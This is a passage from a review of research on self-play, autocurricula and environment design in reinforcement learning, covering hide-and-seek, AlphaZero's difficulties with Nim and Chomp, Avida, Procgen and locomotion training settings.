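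Since the table can also contain a plain ladder, the theorem implies that tic-tac-toe has a depth of at least 47 over all possible players, more than the 40 that Cauwet and colleagues estimate for Go. Depth is therefore meaningful only for a stated set of players, and comparing games requires choosing the players in a comparable way for each. Similarly, the rules allow enormous cycles, but this does not prove that any human or trained program would ever get caught in one.

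### Do these measures explain richness?

Strategic depth measures the result of learning. Finding that Go has around 40 levels of skill requires players at every level, and by then we already know that people keep getting better at Go. The number doesn't explain why Go's rules produce more levels than those of checkers. It also doesn't measure what structure players learn or how well their learning transfers to other tasks.

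The spinning top looks more like an explanation, because it describes how strategies relate to each other. It also implies that a self-play learner with too few opponents may cycle between strategies in the wide middle without improving. But a game can have this shape without being rich. Tic-tac-toe has it, and so does a toy game that Czarnecki and colleagues built, in which both players can see a single bit, initially 0. On each turn, a player flips the bit, leaves it alone, or ends the game by guessing its value, and a correct guess wins. The first player can win immediately by guessing 0. With three turns per player, the game has only 161 strategies, so no sampling was necessary, and they still form a clear spinning top.

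The shape even appears without any rules. Czarnecki and colleagues give each of 1,000 imaginary strategies a random strength S and each pairing some random noise W, and set the result to

f(i, j) = ½(W_ij − W_ji) + Sᵢ − Sⱼ

When strategies' strengths are drawn from a bell curve, most lie near the average. Those strategies are nearly equal, so noise decides many of their games and creates cycles. The few strategies at the extremes differ enough in strength to stay mostly in order. This produces the shape of a spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues offer this as a simple model of Games of Skill, but it also shows that the shape is weak evidence about a game, because many strategies of average strength and some noise are enough to produce it.

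Omidshafiei and colleagues connect their map to the problem problem by generating new tables of results that resemble a chosen game or a blend of two. They generated one table, with 19 strategies, to resemble a mixture of the AlphaStar results and 3 by 3 Go. Such a table shows which strategies beat which, but contains no board, pieces or moves. A designer of environments needs rules, and someone would still have to find ones that lead to those results.

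The choice of games also creates a selection effect. Czarnecki and colleagues looked for what games that humans find engaging have in common. Apart from artificial examples, the games that passed are played for fun, and those that failed are mostly exercises from game theory. Games with no room for improvement, or with a first level of skill that nobody can reach, rarely become popular enough to enter such a study. Browne argues that traditional games survive if players can easily pick up strategies, because such games are easy to learn, easy to teach and interesting to play. A project that Browne leads selects 1,000 traditional games for study partly by how many people have played them and how many similar games followed.

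Mū Tōrere, which has only 46 legal positions, shows how a small change in rules can ruin a game. Browne reports that at least two historians left out a restriction on the opening moves because it seemed trivial, and that without it a player can win on the first move. The version that people kept playing has the restriction. A collection of traditional games contains very few broken versions, so it can't show how often a set of rules produces a ladder of skill levels or which rules are responsible. That would require measuring unselected games, including dull ones, with the same kinds of players.

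## Self-play experiments: when opponents keep setting new problems, and when they do not

Self-play experiments begin with players who can do almost nothing, whereas existing games already have players with some skill. Researchers can therefore watch each level of skill appear, or fail to appear. They can also change the environment and run the whole process again, which nobody can do with the history of chess.

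### How opponents could replace a designer

Leibo and colleagues argue that learners who share an environment can keep supplying one another with new problems:

1. A learner has to find a good strategy and also a way of carrying it out through elementary actions. A plan to build a fort is useless to an agent that cannot push a box.
2. How well a strategy works depends on what the other learners are doing.
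3. When one learner changes its strategy, some of the others' policies gain value and some lose it. Leibo and colleagues call such a change a *challenge*.
4. The others adapt, and their new policies are a challenge for the first learner.
5. The exchange can continue, which gives the learners an autocurriculum that nobody designed.

Suppose two teams play hide-and-seek in a yard with some boxes and a ramp. While the hiders run about in the open, a seeker gains nothing by moving the ramp. Once the hiders shut themselves in behind the boxes, a seeker who can use the ramp to climb over does much better than one who can't. The hiders have given the seekers a new problem to solve, even though the yard is the same.

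This also suggests how a learner might discover behaviour it would almost never find by chance. An agent usually gives up some reward to explore. In an autocurriculum, it can follow the best policy it has and still meet unfamiliar situations, because the other agents keep changing. Leibo and colleagues call this *exploration by exploitation*. It can help a learner stuck with a mediocre policy that is hard to improve by small steps, because an opponent's new strategy may make that policy so bad that almost any change helps.

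Challenges can also come from failures of cooperation. Suppose herders share a pasture, and each gains by grazing one more animal, but if everyone does it, the grass dies. The herders could punish anyone who overgrazes, but punishing takes effort, and each would rather leave it to someone else. They could make a second rule against leaving it to others, but someone would have to enforce that rule too. Leibo and colleagues suspect that solving one such problem always creates another elsewhere, so that a group's own members can generate an autocurriculum. They cite simulations in which some agents learned to punish others for taking too much, but the idea of a long sequence of rules, each enforcing the one before, is still a conjecture.

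They also point out that an autocurriculum may cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Forgetting makes this more likely, because an agent that no longer knows how to beat an old strategy is vulnerable to it again. They answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula will produce enough variety to solve the problem problem. They suggest that humans escaped these cycles because culture preserves old innovations. That may be right, but we can't test it by rerunning human history without culture.

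### The AlphaZero loop

The best-known successes of self-play are AlphaZero's, in Go, chess and shogi. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe how the training works. The program starts with the rules and a neural network with random weights. For a position s, the network outputs a probability P(s, a) for each legal move a, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The program then repeats these steps:

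1. *Search.* Before each move, it looks ahead through a number of simulated continuations. At each position in a simulation, it follows the move with the largest value of Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)). Q is the average result of the move so far, N counts how often the search has tried a move, the sum runs over all legal moves b, and c sets how much the search favours moves that it has rarely tried.
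2. *Play.* It plays both sides of the game, mostly choosing the moves that the search visited most.
3. *Learn.* It adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's visit counts and its values move towards the actual results of the games.

The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone. When the network learns to imitate the search, the next search starts from a better network and can improve on it again. This loop works only if the search can improve on the network's first guesses and the result of a game between two weak players carries some information about which positions were good.

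### Sumo

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) tried self-play with simulated bodies in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. In their sumo game, two humanoids with 17 powered joints or two four-legged "ants" with eight face each other in a round arena. A figure that knocks the other over or pushes it out of the ring gets a reward of 1,000, and the loser gets −1,000. In a draw, both get −1,000.

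In sumo and three other contests, including a penalty shoot-out, the agents learned to run, block, duck, tackle, kick and fool their opponents. Bansal and colleagues conclude that competition can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment. The rules of sumo are short, but the simulated physics is more complicated, and some of the complexity of tackling surely comes from having a body that can fall over.

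The agents also needed two kinds of help. A beginner that can't stand up will almost never win through anything it did, so the reward for winning teaches it very little. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a second reward at every step for basics such as standing and moving, and gradually removed it:

r_t = α_t · s_t + (1 − α_t) · [t = T] · R

Here s_t is the reward for basic skills, R is the reward for the contest, given only at the final step T, and α_t falls steadily to zero. In a typical run, the agents received the extra reward s_t for only the first 10–15% of training.

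The other kind of help was choosing which opponents the agents trained against. When each agent trained against the latest version of its rival, one often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked much better. Bansal and colleagues give the example of simulated ants racing past each other to opposite goals, whose rewards were far more stable when they trained against older opponents.

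### Six stages of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, is the most detailed record of an autocurriculum. It describes a hide-and-seek game with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of it, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider gets 1 at every step when no seeker can see any of the hiders, and −1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite. The only other reward term is a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents are not directly rewarded for touching a box.

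| Stage | Who adapts | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away | – |
| 2 | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | Push a ramp to the shelter and jump in | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the area first | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | about 380 million |
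| 6 | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building | later |

Baker and colleagues expected stage 4 to be the last. In stage 5, which they call box surfing, an agent stands on a box while holding it and pushes itself along. The designers had not planned for the simulation's physics to allow this, yet a third of the stages depended on it.

The opponents were there in every version of the game, but the number of stages changed with the layout:

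| Agents per team | Boxes | Walls | Starting places | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | none | random | 4 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | none | random | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | none | fixed | 2 |

With one agent per team and seven boxes, removing the walls cut the number of stages from six to two, leaving hiders to run away and use boxes as movable shields. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because random layouts make an agent more likely to discover a use for an object by chance. But walls can also form part of a shelter, so a hider in a corner needs fewer boxes. The experiment removed both the variety and the corners. In a simpler version with fixed inner walls, movable doorways, two boxes and one ramp, agents still went through much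 the same first four stages, which suggests that having walls to build against matters apart from the variety of layouts.

The amount of data in each learning update also mattered. With the standard batch size of 64,000, agents reached stage 4 in 34 hours. With 32,000 they needed only slightly more games, but with 16,000 or 8,000 they never reached that stage.

Baker and colleagues also tested agents in the same world without competition, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely visited. When novelty depended only on the boxes' positions, a lone agent moved around and pushed the boxes a lot. When it depended on everything the agents could observe, they could find enough new situations to collect the reward while hardly touching the boxes. The designers had to specify which part of the world was interesting for these agents, while the hiders and seekers learned this by competing.

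### Did the skills transfer?

Baker and colleagues then gave the hide-and-seek agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. The researchers compared these agents with agents that had learned by the visit-count method and with agents that started from scratch.

| Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Lock a box somewhere in six rooms and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
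| Lock four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went behind a wall on each side | Slightly worse than visit-count training |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower |

The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues think the skills were so entangled with the original game that further training could not easily reuse them. They also tested agents from each of the six stages. Agents from stage 6 did 20% better than those from stage 1 at locking a box and returning. But the stage 1 agents, which had never used a tool, did about as well as the rest on the two building tasks, and they were the best at counting hidden boxes, an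 ability the later agents had lost.

Hide-and-seek therefore had a good deal of room for improvement but produced only modest transfer, even to tasks in almost the same world. The room for improvement also ran out, and Baker and colleagues say the game is unlikely to produce a seventh stage unless someone changes it, even though the opponents would still be rewarded for winning.

### Constant change without progress

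Strategies can also keep changing without getting better. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013), Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer simulated pairs of players who learn games with dozens of possible moves. They filled the payoff tables with random numbers and controlled how far the players' interests conflicted. Some games were zero-sum, while in others both players always received the same payoff. After each round, a player updated the probability x_i of choosing move i:

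x_i(t + 1) ∝ x_i(t)^(1 − α) · exp(β · u_i(t))

Here u_i is the move's expected payoff against the opponent's current choices, α is how quickly the player forgets, and β is how strongly the player favours better moves.

Players with short memories settled into a stable pattern. Players with long memories whose interests mostly agreed settled into any one of a huge number of stable patterns. But when players had long memories and conflicting interests, their choices often fluctuated forever. The fluctuations could be so complicated that they were effectively random.

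Each of these players faces an endless series of challenges in Leibo and colleagues' sense, because the best reply keeps changing. But the list of moves never grows, and a table of random numbers has no general pattern to discover, so the players only shift their probabilities among the same moves. This means that changing strategies are not evidence of progress. It doesn't imply that programs will cycle through the same strategies at Go, because these players are much simpler than AlphaZero, which has a network and a search.

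Hide-and-seek provides better evidence because its later strategies include the earlier ones. At stage 6, the hiders lock the ramps and boxes and still build a shelter.

### Nim, where the loop stalls

The AlphaZero loop fails on some games even though their rules and best strategies are simple. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an *impartial game*, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. Chess is *partisan* because each player can move only their own pieces.

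Mathematicians have known how to play Nim perfectly since 1901. Take heaps of 1, 3 and 5, and write each number in binary:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The *nim-sum* has a 1 in each column with an odd number of 1s and a 0 in the others. Here all three columns have an odd number of 1s, so the nim-sum is 111, or 7. A player who faces a nim-sum of 0 loses against perfect play. From any other position, the player can make the nim-sum 0 in one move.

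A player can find the winning move by combining each heap with the nim-sum, using the same odd-or-even rule. Combining 5 (101) with 7 (111) gives 2 (010), so the winning move is to reduce the heap of 5 to 2. That leaves heaps of 1, 2 and 3, with two 1s in the twos column and two in the ones column. Combining 3 with 7 gives 4, and combining 1 with 7 gives 6, but a player can't add counters, so no other move wins. Any move the opponent makes next leaves at least one column odd, and the first player can always make every column even again.

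The difficulty for a neural network is *parity*, whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that each reduce its errors. This works well when a crude rule is better than none. In chess, for example, the player with more pieces usually wins, so a network can learn to count pieces first and refine its judgement later.

No crude rule predicts parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, better than guessing. Of the eight strings of three binary digits, four are odd. Four of the eight begin with 1, and two of those are odd (100 and 111) while two are even (101 and 110). Of the two strings that begin with 10, one is odd and the other is even. A learner therefore does better than guessing only when it uses all three digits together. With 50 digits, a network that correctly uses 49 of them still does no better than guessing,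 so its error rate doesn't show that it is close.

This is exactly true only if all strings are equally likely. In self-play, some positions come up more often than others, which leaves some weak patterns for a network to find. But self-play also adds mistakes to the training data. A beginner may lose from heaps of 1, 3 and 5, which is a winning position, and the program will then record it as a losing one. Zhou and Riis found in earlier work that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network no better than guessing at the parity of moderately long strings.

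### Adding heaps

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, then added a heap of 11 and another of 13. They gave the program more search on the larger boards.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Accuracy at telling winning from losing positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
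| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

The scores in the last column are hard to interpret without knowing how well a constant guess would do. On the five-heap board, the first four heaps can have 384 combinations of sizes, and for each of them exactly one size of the fifth heap makes the nim-sum 0. So 384 of the 3,840 positions are losing, and a program that always answered "winning" would be right 90% of the time. On seven heaps, it would be right more than 92% of the time, so a score of 50% is much worse than a constant guess.

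The choice of moves is better evidence. The network picked winning moves far more often than a random player with five heaps, but hardly more often with seven. Its ratings against older versions of itself followed a similar pattern. They rose quickly with five heaps, rose slowly with six, and levelled off after about 420 rounds of training with seven.

More search didn't help the seven-heap program. From the opening position, taking 7 counters from the heap of 11 is a winning move. After more than 4 million simulations, the search had used 1.2% of them on that move, less than the roughly 2% it would have used if it had divided them equally among all 49 moves.

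Even the five-heap program misjudged some positions. In the opening position, it gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, removing the whole heap of 9. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to a losing move, and 4 million simulations did not correct the error. Zhou and Riis call a player that can win from the opening position a *champion*, and one that finds the best move in any position an *expert*. If the game opens with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1, for example, a champion only has to remember to take the heap of 2, while an expert also has to tell whether the number of remaining heaps of 1 is odd or even.

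Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments on the five-heap board to find the cause. In one, they replaced the network with a table that stores a separate entry for each position. With the same training loop, the table reached 80% accuracy at choosing moves, about twice the network's. This suggests that the network was the problem on this board, but a table is no use on large boards because it learns nothing about positions it has not visited.

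In the other experiment, one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player with nothing left to take loses, so the best policy is always to take a single counter. The program learned this within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis see this as evidence that parity causes the trouble in ordinary Nim. The result fits that explanation, but "take one" is about the easiest policy possible, so the program might also have struggled with a hard rule that didn't involve parity.

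Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they haven't shown that AlphaZero can't learn Nim. Their network was small, and a different design might do better. But similar blind spots do appear in stronger programs. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move in a chess position that Zhou and Riis designed to work like a small game of Nim. Its search found the winning move almost at once, which is possible when few moves matter.

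### Showing the network the previous position

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proposes changing the network's input. Riis proves that a network with a fixed number of layers and strict limits on its weights can't compute parity for inputs of every length, and so can't play perfect Nim on every board from the current position alone. Ordinary networks fall outside this class, and Riis does not claim that the proof explains why they fail in training.

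One way around the limit is to show the network the previous position as well. Suppose you leave heaps of 1, 2 and 3, with a nim-sum of 0, and your opponent reduces the 3 to 1. The new nim-sum depends only on the heap that changed, so you can find it without counting the 1s across the whole board. Combining 3 (binary 11) with 1 (01) gives 2 (10), so you need a heap that shrinks when combined with 2. The heap of 2 becomes 0, which leaves 1 and 1.

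Riis tested this on boards of 20 heaps with a million examples of correct replies. A network that saw both the previous and current positions learned to reply correctly. The network that saw only the current position did badly, and Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a demonstration page for the research, describes it as staying close to chance. The rules are identical in both cases, and a perfect player doesn't need the previous position, but for this learner the extra information turned a problem without partial progress into an easy one.

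But these networks learned from correct answers, not from self-play. The shortcut also works only after someone has reached a nim-sum of 0, so it doesn't help a player find the first winning move. Riis describes another network that would work from any position by reading the heaps one at a time and keeping a running nim-sum. Such a network can exist, but it is an open question whether self-play would ever find it.

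### Connect Four and Chomp

If impartial games were AlphaZero's only difficulty, it should have no trouble with partisan games small enough for a computer to solve. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested this in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* by comparing Connect Four, which is partisan, with Chomp, which is impartial. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

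The experiment compared three kinds of program: plain AlphaZero, a version that also received recent positions as input, and a version given extra training on best moves from a perfect solver. The table gives the percentage of moves that agreed with the solver, over 60 games for each program on each board.

| Game | Plain AlphaZero | With recent positions | With the solver's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
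| Connect Four | 78.5% | – | 84.9% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 48.3% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 46.3% | 100% |

Plain AlphaZero played no perfect games on any of these boards, including Connect Four, but on square Chomp boards it matched the solver on every winning turn in the sample games. Square boards have a simple winning plan. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, then answers each move in the row with the same move in the column, and vice versa. Nobody knows such a simple plan for rectangular boards in general.

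So AlphaZero can play an impartial game perfectly, at least from the starting position, and can fail to play a partisan one perfectly. Its success seems to depend on whether the good moves follow a pattern that the training loop can find. Giving it recent positions didn't help in Chomp, probably because a move can remove a large block of squares, whereas a move in Nim makes a simple local change that can be tracked.

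Trained on the solver's moves, the program played all 60 games perfectly on the 10 by 11 board, so a network of this size can store the right moves for those games. The program had lacked good training data, whereas Zhou and Riis blame the network itself in the case of Nim. The training-data explanation has limits, because on random positions from the same board, the program found a best move in only 29 of 35 cases. Self-play also can't supply a solver's answers, since it is meant for games that nobody has solved.

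Kong and colleagues suggest that weak play corrupts the data, because a player often wins from a losing position. In plain AlphaZero's Connect Four games, this happened in 14% of losing positions. In Chomp the rate was only 3–4%, which seems too low to explain the failures there, though these figures come from fully trained programs and the rate may have been higher earlier in training.

Requiring perfect play is also a stricter test than this report's question needs. AlphaZero does not play chess or Go perfectly either, and if it did, it would have no room left to improve at them. The warning sign is a learner that stops improving while it is still far from perfect. This happened in seven-heap Nim, and probably also on the rectangular Chomp boards, where the networks' errors fell quickly and then levelled off at a high value.

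### Conditions beyond an opponent

In the version of Nim where each player has separate heaps, neither player can affect the other's counters. Taking one counter at a time is best whatever the other player does, so nothing one player learns challenges the other. After ten rounds, the program had nothing left to learn from this game. An opponent makes an environment richer only if the opponent's strategy changes what is best for the learner, as White's does in Go.

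The environment must also give players enough material to respond to their opponents in new ways. The hide-and-seek experiments are the best evidence for this, since the same teams went through six stages of strategy with one arrangement of walls and only two with another. The material can be uniform, like the stones in Go, but players must be able to combine it in new ways.

The case for keeping old opponents is more mixed. It helped in Bansal and colleagues' contests, and it should protect a learner against forgotten strategies in any game where many strategies beat one another in cycles. But AlphaZero became superhuman at Go and chess with the current network playing both sides, so some games evidently don't require old opponents.

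The most widely supported condition is that the next improvement must be within the learner's reach. The sumo wrestlers needed a reward for standing up before they could learn from winning, and the Nim networks had no partial rule to build on. Baker and colleagues found the same limit in a variant of hide-and-seek where hiders could also eat food while out of sight. Each time they ate a piece, another appeared somewhere in a central square, so they needed a fort large enough to cover the whole square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as those of the play area, the hiders learned to build such a fort after about 15 billion steps. They needed 45 billion when the sides were a fifth as long, and when they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

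## Experiments that change one feature of the environment

The hide-and-seek experiment with food varied one feature of the environment and kept the learner the same. In such experiments, any difference in what the learner ends up doing must come from the environment or from chance. One of the earliest used evolution instead of reinforcement learning.

### Rewards along the way

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida, a simulation in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each program is a string of instructions from a set of 26. The ancestor was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself. A program runs faster, and so leaves more copies, if it reads 32-bit strings and outputs the correct result of a logic function.

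NAND is the only logic operation among the 26 instructions, so programs have to build the other functions out of it. The hardest of the nine functions is EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and needs at least five NANDs. Performing a function that needs at least n NANDs multiplies a program's speed by 2ⁿ, so the easiest functions double it and EQU multiplies it by 32. The experiment varied only which functions earned this bonus.

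| Functions that earned a bonus | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

Each population had 3,600 programs and ran for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. The EQU-only populations produced 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a bonus, so they did not fail for lack of attempts.

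No single simpler function was essential for EQU to evolve. The middle row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in each. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced every ancestor of the first program to perform EQU. That program needed 35 of its 60 instructions for EQU, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had cut fitness by more than half, yet EQU stopped working when they reversed it.

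This is strong evidence about room for improvement. Like the combination lock, EQU is almost impossible to reach in one leap, and rewards for partial success made it reachable. However, populations rewarded only for EQU tended to have shorter programs, and programs that discovered EQU had usually grown longer first, so some of the effect may come from program length.

The order in which an agent meets easy and hard obstacles can affect learning even when the reward stays the same. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) used a version of PPO to train a simulated two-legged walker, rewarding it mainly for moving forward. One course mixed low and high hurdles at random. On another, the hurdles grew taller along the track, so a walker that fell early met only low ones. The walker trained on the second course improved faster in tests on both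 low and high hurdles. They published learning curves for this comparison from only one representative walker, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the advantage is.

### More variety

Heess and colleagues also trained walkers and four-legged bodies on courses with gaps, walls or platforms. Without any reward for specific movements, the walker learned to jump over gaps and crouch under platforms, and eventually cleared hurdles nearly as tall as itself. These skills appeared in run after run. A humanoid body with 21 powered joints gave much less consistent results, although some runs succeeded on every kind of terrain.

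A further experiment compared bodies trained on flat ground with bodies trained on hurdles, in tests that changed the friction, slope or roughness of the ground, or the strength of the joints. Hurdle training gave a clear advantage in some of these tests. But a hurdle course is both harder and more varied than flat ground, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty.

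Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, better isolated the amount of variety. They trained PPO agents on each of the 16 games in their Procgen collection, using between 100 and 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps per agent. An agent with 100 levels therefore had about 2 million steps per level, while one with 100,000 had about 2,000.

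In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also improved performance on the training levels, even though the agent practised each one less. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an unplanned curriculum created by the mix of easy and hard levels.

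Another of their experiments shows that the number of levels in a game can overstate the variety an agent learns from. Agents played the levels in a fixed order, moving on only after a success and returning to the first level after a failure. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the 20th level. They became competent at the first several levels but did so badly on a random sequence of levels that they had evidently learned almost nothing general.

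Procgen measures transfer only to new levels that follow the same rules as the training levels. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an agent could combine familiar words in new ways. The agent stood in a simulated room with two objects and received instructions such as "find a box" or "find not a box". It practised finding every object, but practised the "not" instructions with only some of them and was then tested on "not" instructions with the rest.

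When the agent practised "not" with 6 different words, it got 40% of the new instructions right, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. It tended to go to the object it was supposed to avoid. It scored 60% with 40 words and 78% with 100. Accuracy on the practised instructions fell from 100% to 91% as the number of words rose from 6 to 100, so variety improved transfer but made the training harder.

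*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines how variety affects an agent that has to keep learning, whereas the studies above tested agents that had stopped learning. The paper introduces Banyan, a grid world in which an agent carries objects and combines them to make a goal object. The rules for combining objects never change, but the experimenter can independently vary the map, the objects in a recipe, and the recipe's shape (which steps depend on which others).

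Agents first trained on one collection of tasks, then moved to another with new maps, objects or recipe shapes. When the first collection had little variety, their success rate dropped sharply after the move. As variety increased, the drop shrank towards zero for all three kinds of variety and for two learning algorithms, PPO and PQN. But variety does not always remove the drop. In a version with continuous movement, going from 1 to 1,000 sets of objects reduced it from about 95 percentage points to about 50.

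Of the kinds of variety tested, only adding recipe shapes clearly helped agents retain what they had learned from the first collection after training on the second. Seth and colleagues explain that the same order of steps works on any map and with any objects, but each new shape needs its own order.

The benefit did not carry over to a longer series. When agents worked through ten collections in a row, those with 16 maps and 16 recipe shapes per collection kept improving, from 69% success at the end of the first collection to 94% at the end of the tenth. With 256 of each, success rose only from 79% at the end of the third collection to 81% at the end of the tenth. These agents' success on the first collection rose from 77% to 93%, although they never practised it again.

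The agents trained on the most variety were therefore still learning what all the collections had in common, but had become worse at learning what was specific to a new one. Seth and colleagues suspect that early experience biases what a network learns later. The same pattern appeared with larger networks, a transformer, three continual-learning methods and a different physics-based world. Most of the long runs used only three random seeds, but a chance result is unlikely because the pattern recurred across set-ups. The older advice to add as much variety as possible now looks safe mainly for agents that will not learn anything afterwards.

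### What the learner sees

Agents can learn different things from two environments that pose the same problem if they see those environments differently. Hill and colleagues trained agents to lift ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed, then tested whether the agents could put the other seven there. They trained five agents with each of three views of the environment.

| View | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the other seven objects |
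|---|---|---|
| Whole grid from above | 99% | 40% |
| Part of the grid, centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room in first person | 99% | 63% |

The 3D room differs from the grid in many ways, including its physics and its 26 actions instead of 4. The first two rows are better evidence because only the view changed. Control experiments showed that hiding part of the grid was not enough to help. Hill and colleagues think the centred view works because the agent always appears at the same place in the image, so it has less to relearn when it moves.

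Another experiment compared a moving agent with a network that saw one still image and had to identify whether the described object was on the left or the right. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent scored 100% and the still-image network 80%. The researchers attribute the difference to the many views that the agent gets of each object. However, the still-image network learned from labelled answers instead of rewards, so the views may not account for the whole difference.

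Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, changed the text that a language model reads. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one text-based world at a time, choosing from an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and tested it in the others. Training in one world usually made the model worse in the others, and training in a more realistic world did not prevent this. A model trained on Sokoban did better in the laboratory than one trained on household tasks, although the household is much more like a laboratory.

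Training in Sokoban and the laboratory preserved other skills best, and both worlds combined long descriptions with tasks that took many steps. As the researchers acknowledge, four worlds are too few to establish a pattern. The Sokoban descriptions were also long partly because the researchers chose to list the coordinates of every wall and box, after the model had barely learned from the usual grid of symbols.

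Their follow-up experiment is more informative. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant text to the descriptions, such as a remark that the wall is blue. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. Overall success in the unfamiliar worlds rose in all six comparisons, across three training worlds and two starting versions of the model. Gains calculated from the published success rates range from 6% to 33%, below the maximum gain of 42.5% that the paper reports.

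Most of this gain came from reducing the harm that household training did to performance in the shop. Household training cut one version's success there from 34.4% to 15.2%, but only to 23.8% when the irrelevant text was added. Still, the result complicates the example of flashing lights beside a tic-tac-toe board, because a learner that has to ignore irrelevant details may rely less on the quirks of one environment.

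### Settings that look like details

Settings that papers barely mention can account for much of an environment's effect on learning. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) varied such settings for simulated bodies that learn to walk or run. They used one algorithm, TD3, and ran each experiment ten times.

One setting is the starting pose. The standard version of the two-legged walker begins each attempt in almost the same position. The table shows the results of letting its joints start further from that position, up to a given share of their limits.

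| Range of starting poses in the test | Score after training on the same range | Score after training on the standard pose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pose | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
| 60% | 1,497 | 131 |
| 100% | 585 | 10 |

The walker trained on the standard pose had learned to walk only from that pose. Training on random poses made the problem harder but produced a more robust walker. The effect depends on the body. When tested from random poses, a simulated "half-cheetah" trained on the standard pose did slightly better than one trained on random poses.

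Other settings changed whether the agents learned to walk at all. The walker usually earns a bonus of 1 at every step for staying upright. Without the bonus, it didn't discover a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, it stood still and collected the bonus. Reda and colleagues also changed how many simulation steps each action lasted. One step was best for the walker, two for a four-legged "ant", and three or four for a humanoid. Adding joint positions to the humanoid's observations made it learn faster, although it could in principle have calculated them from the joint angles.

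Time limits cause a subtler problem. TD3 estimates the value of an action as

y = r + γ · Q(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, Q(s′) is the estimated value of what follows, and γ slightly discounts the future. When a body falls, nothing follows, so the second term is zero. Many programs also set it to zero when an attempt reaches its limit of 1,000 steps, which teaches the agent that a perfectly good position is worthless. Keeping the term improved results considerably for the ant and the half-cheetah, which reach the limit more often than the other bodies.

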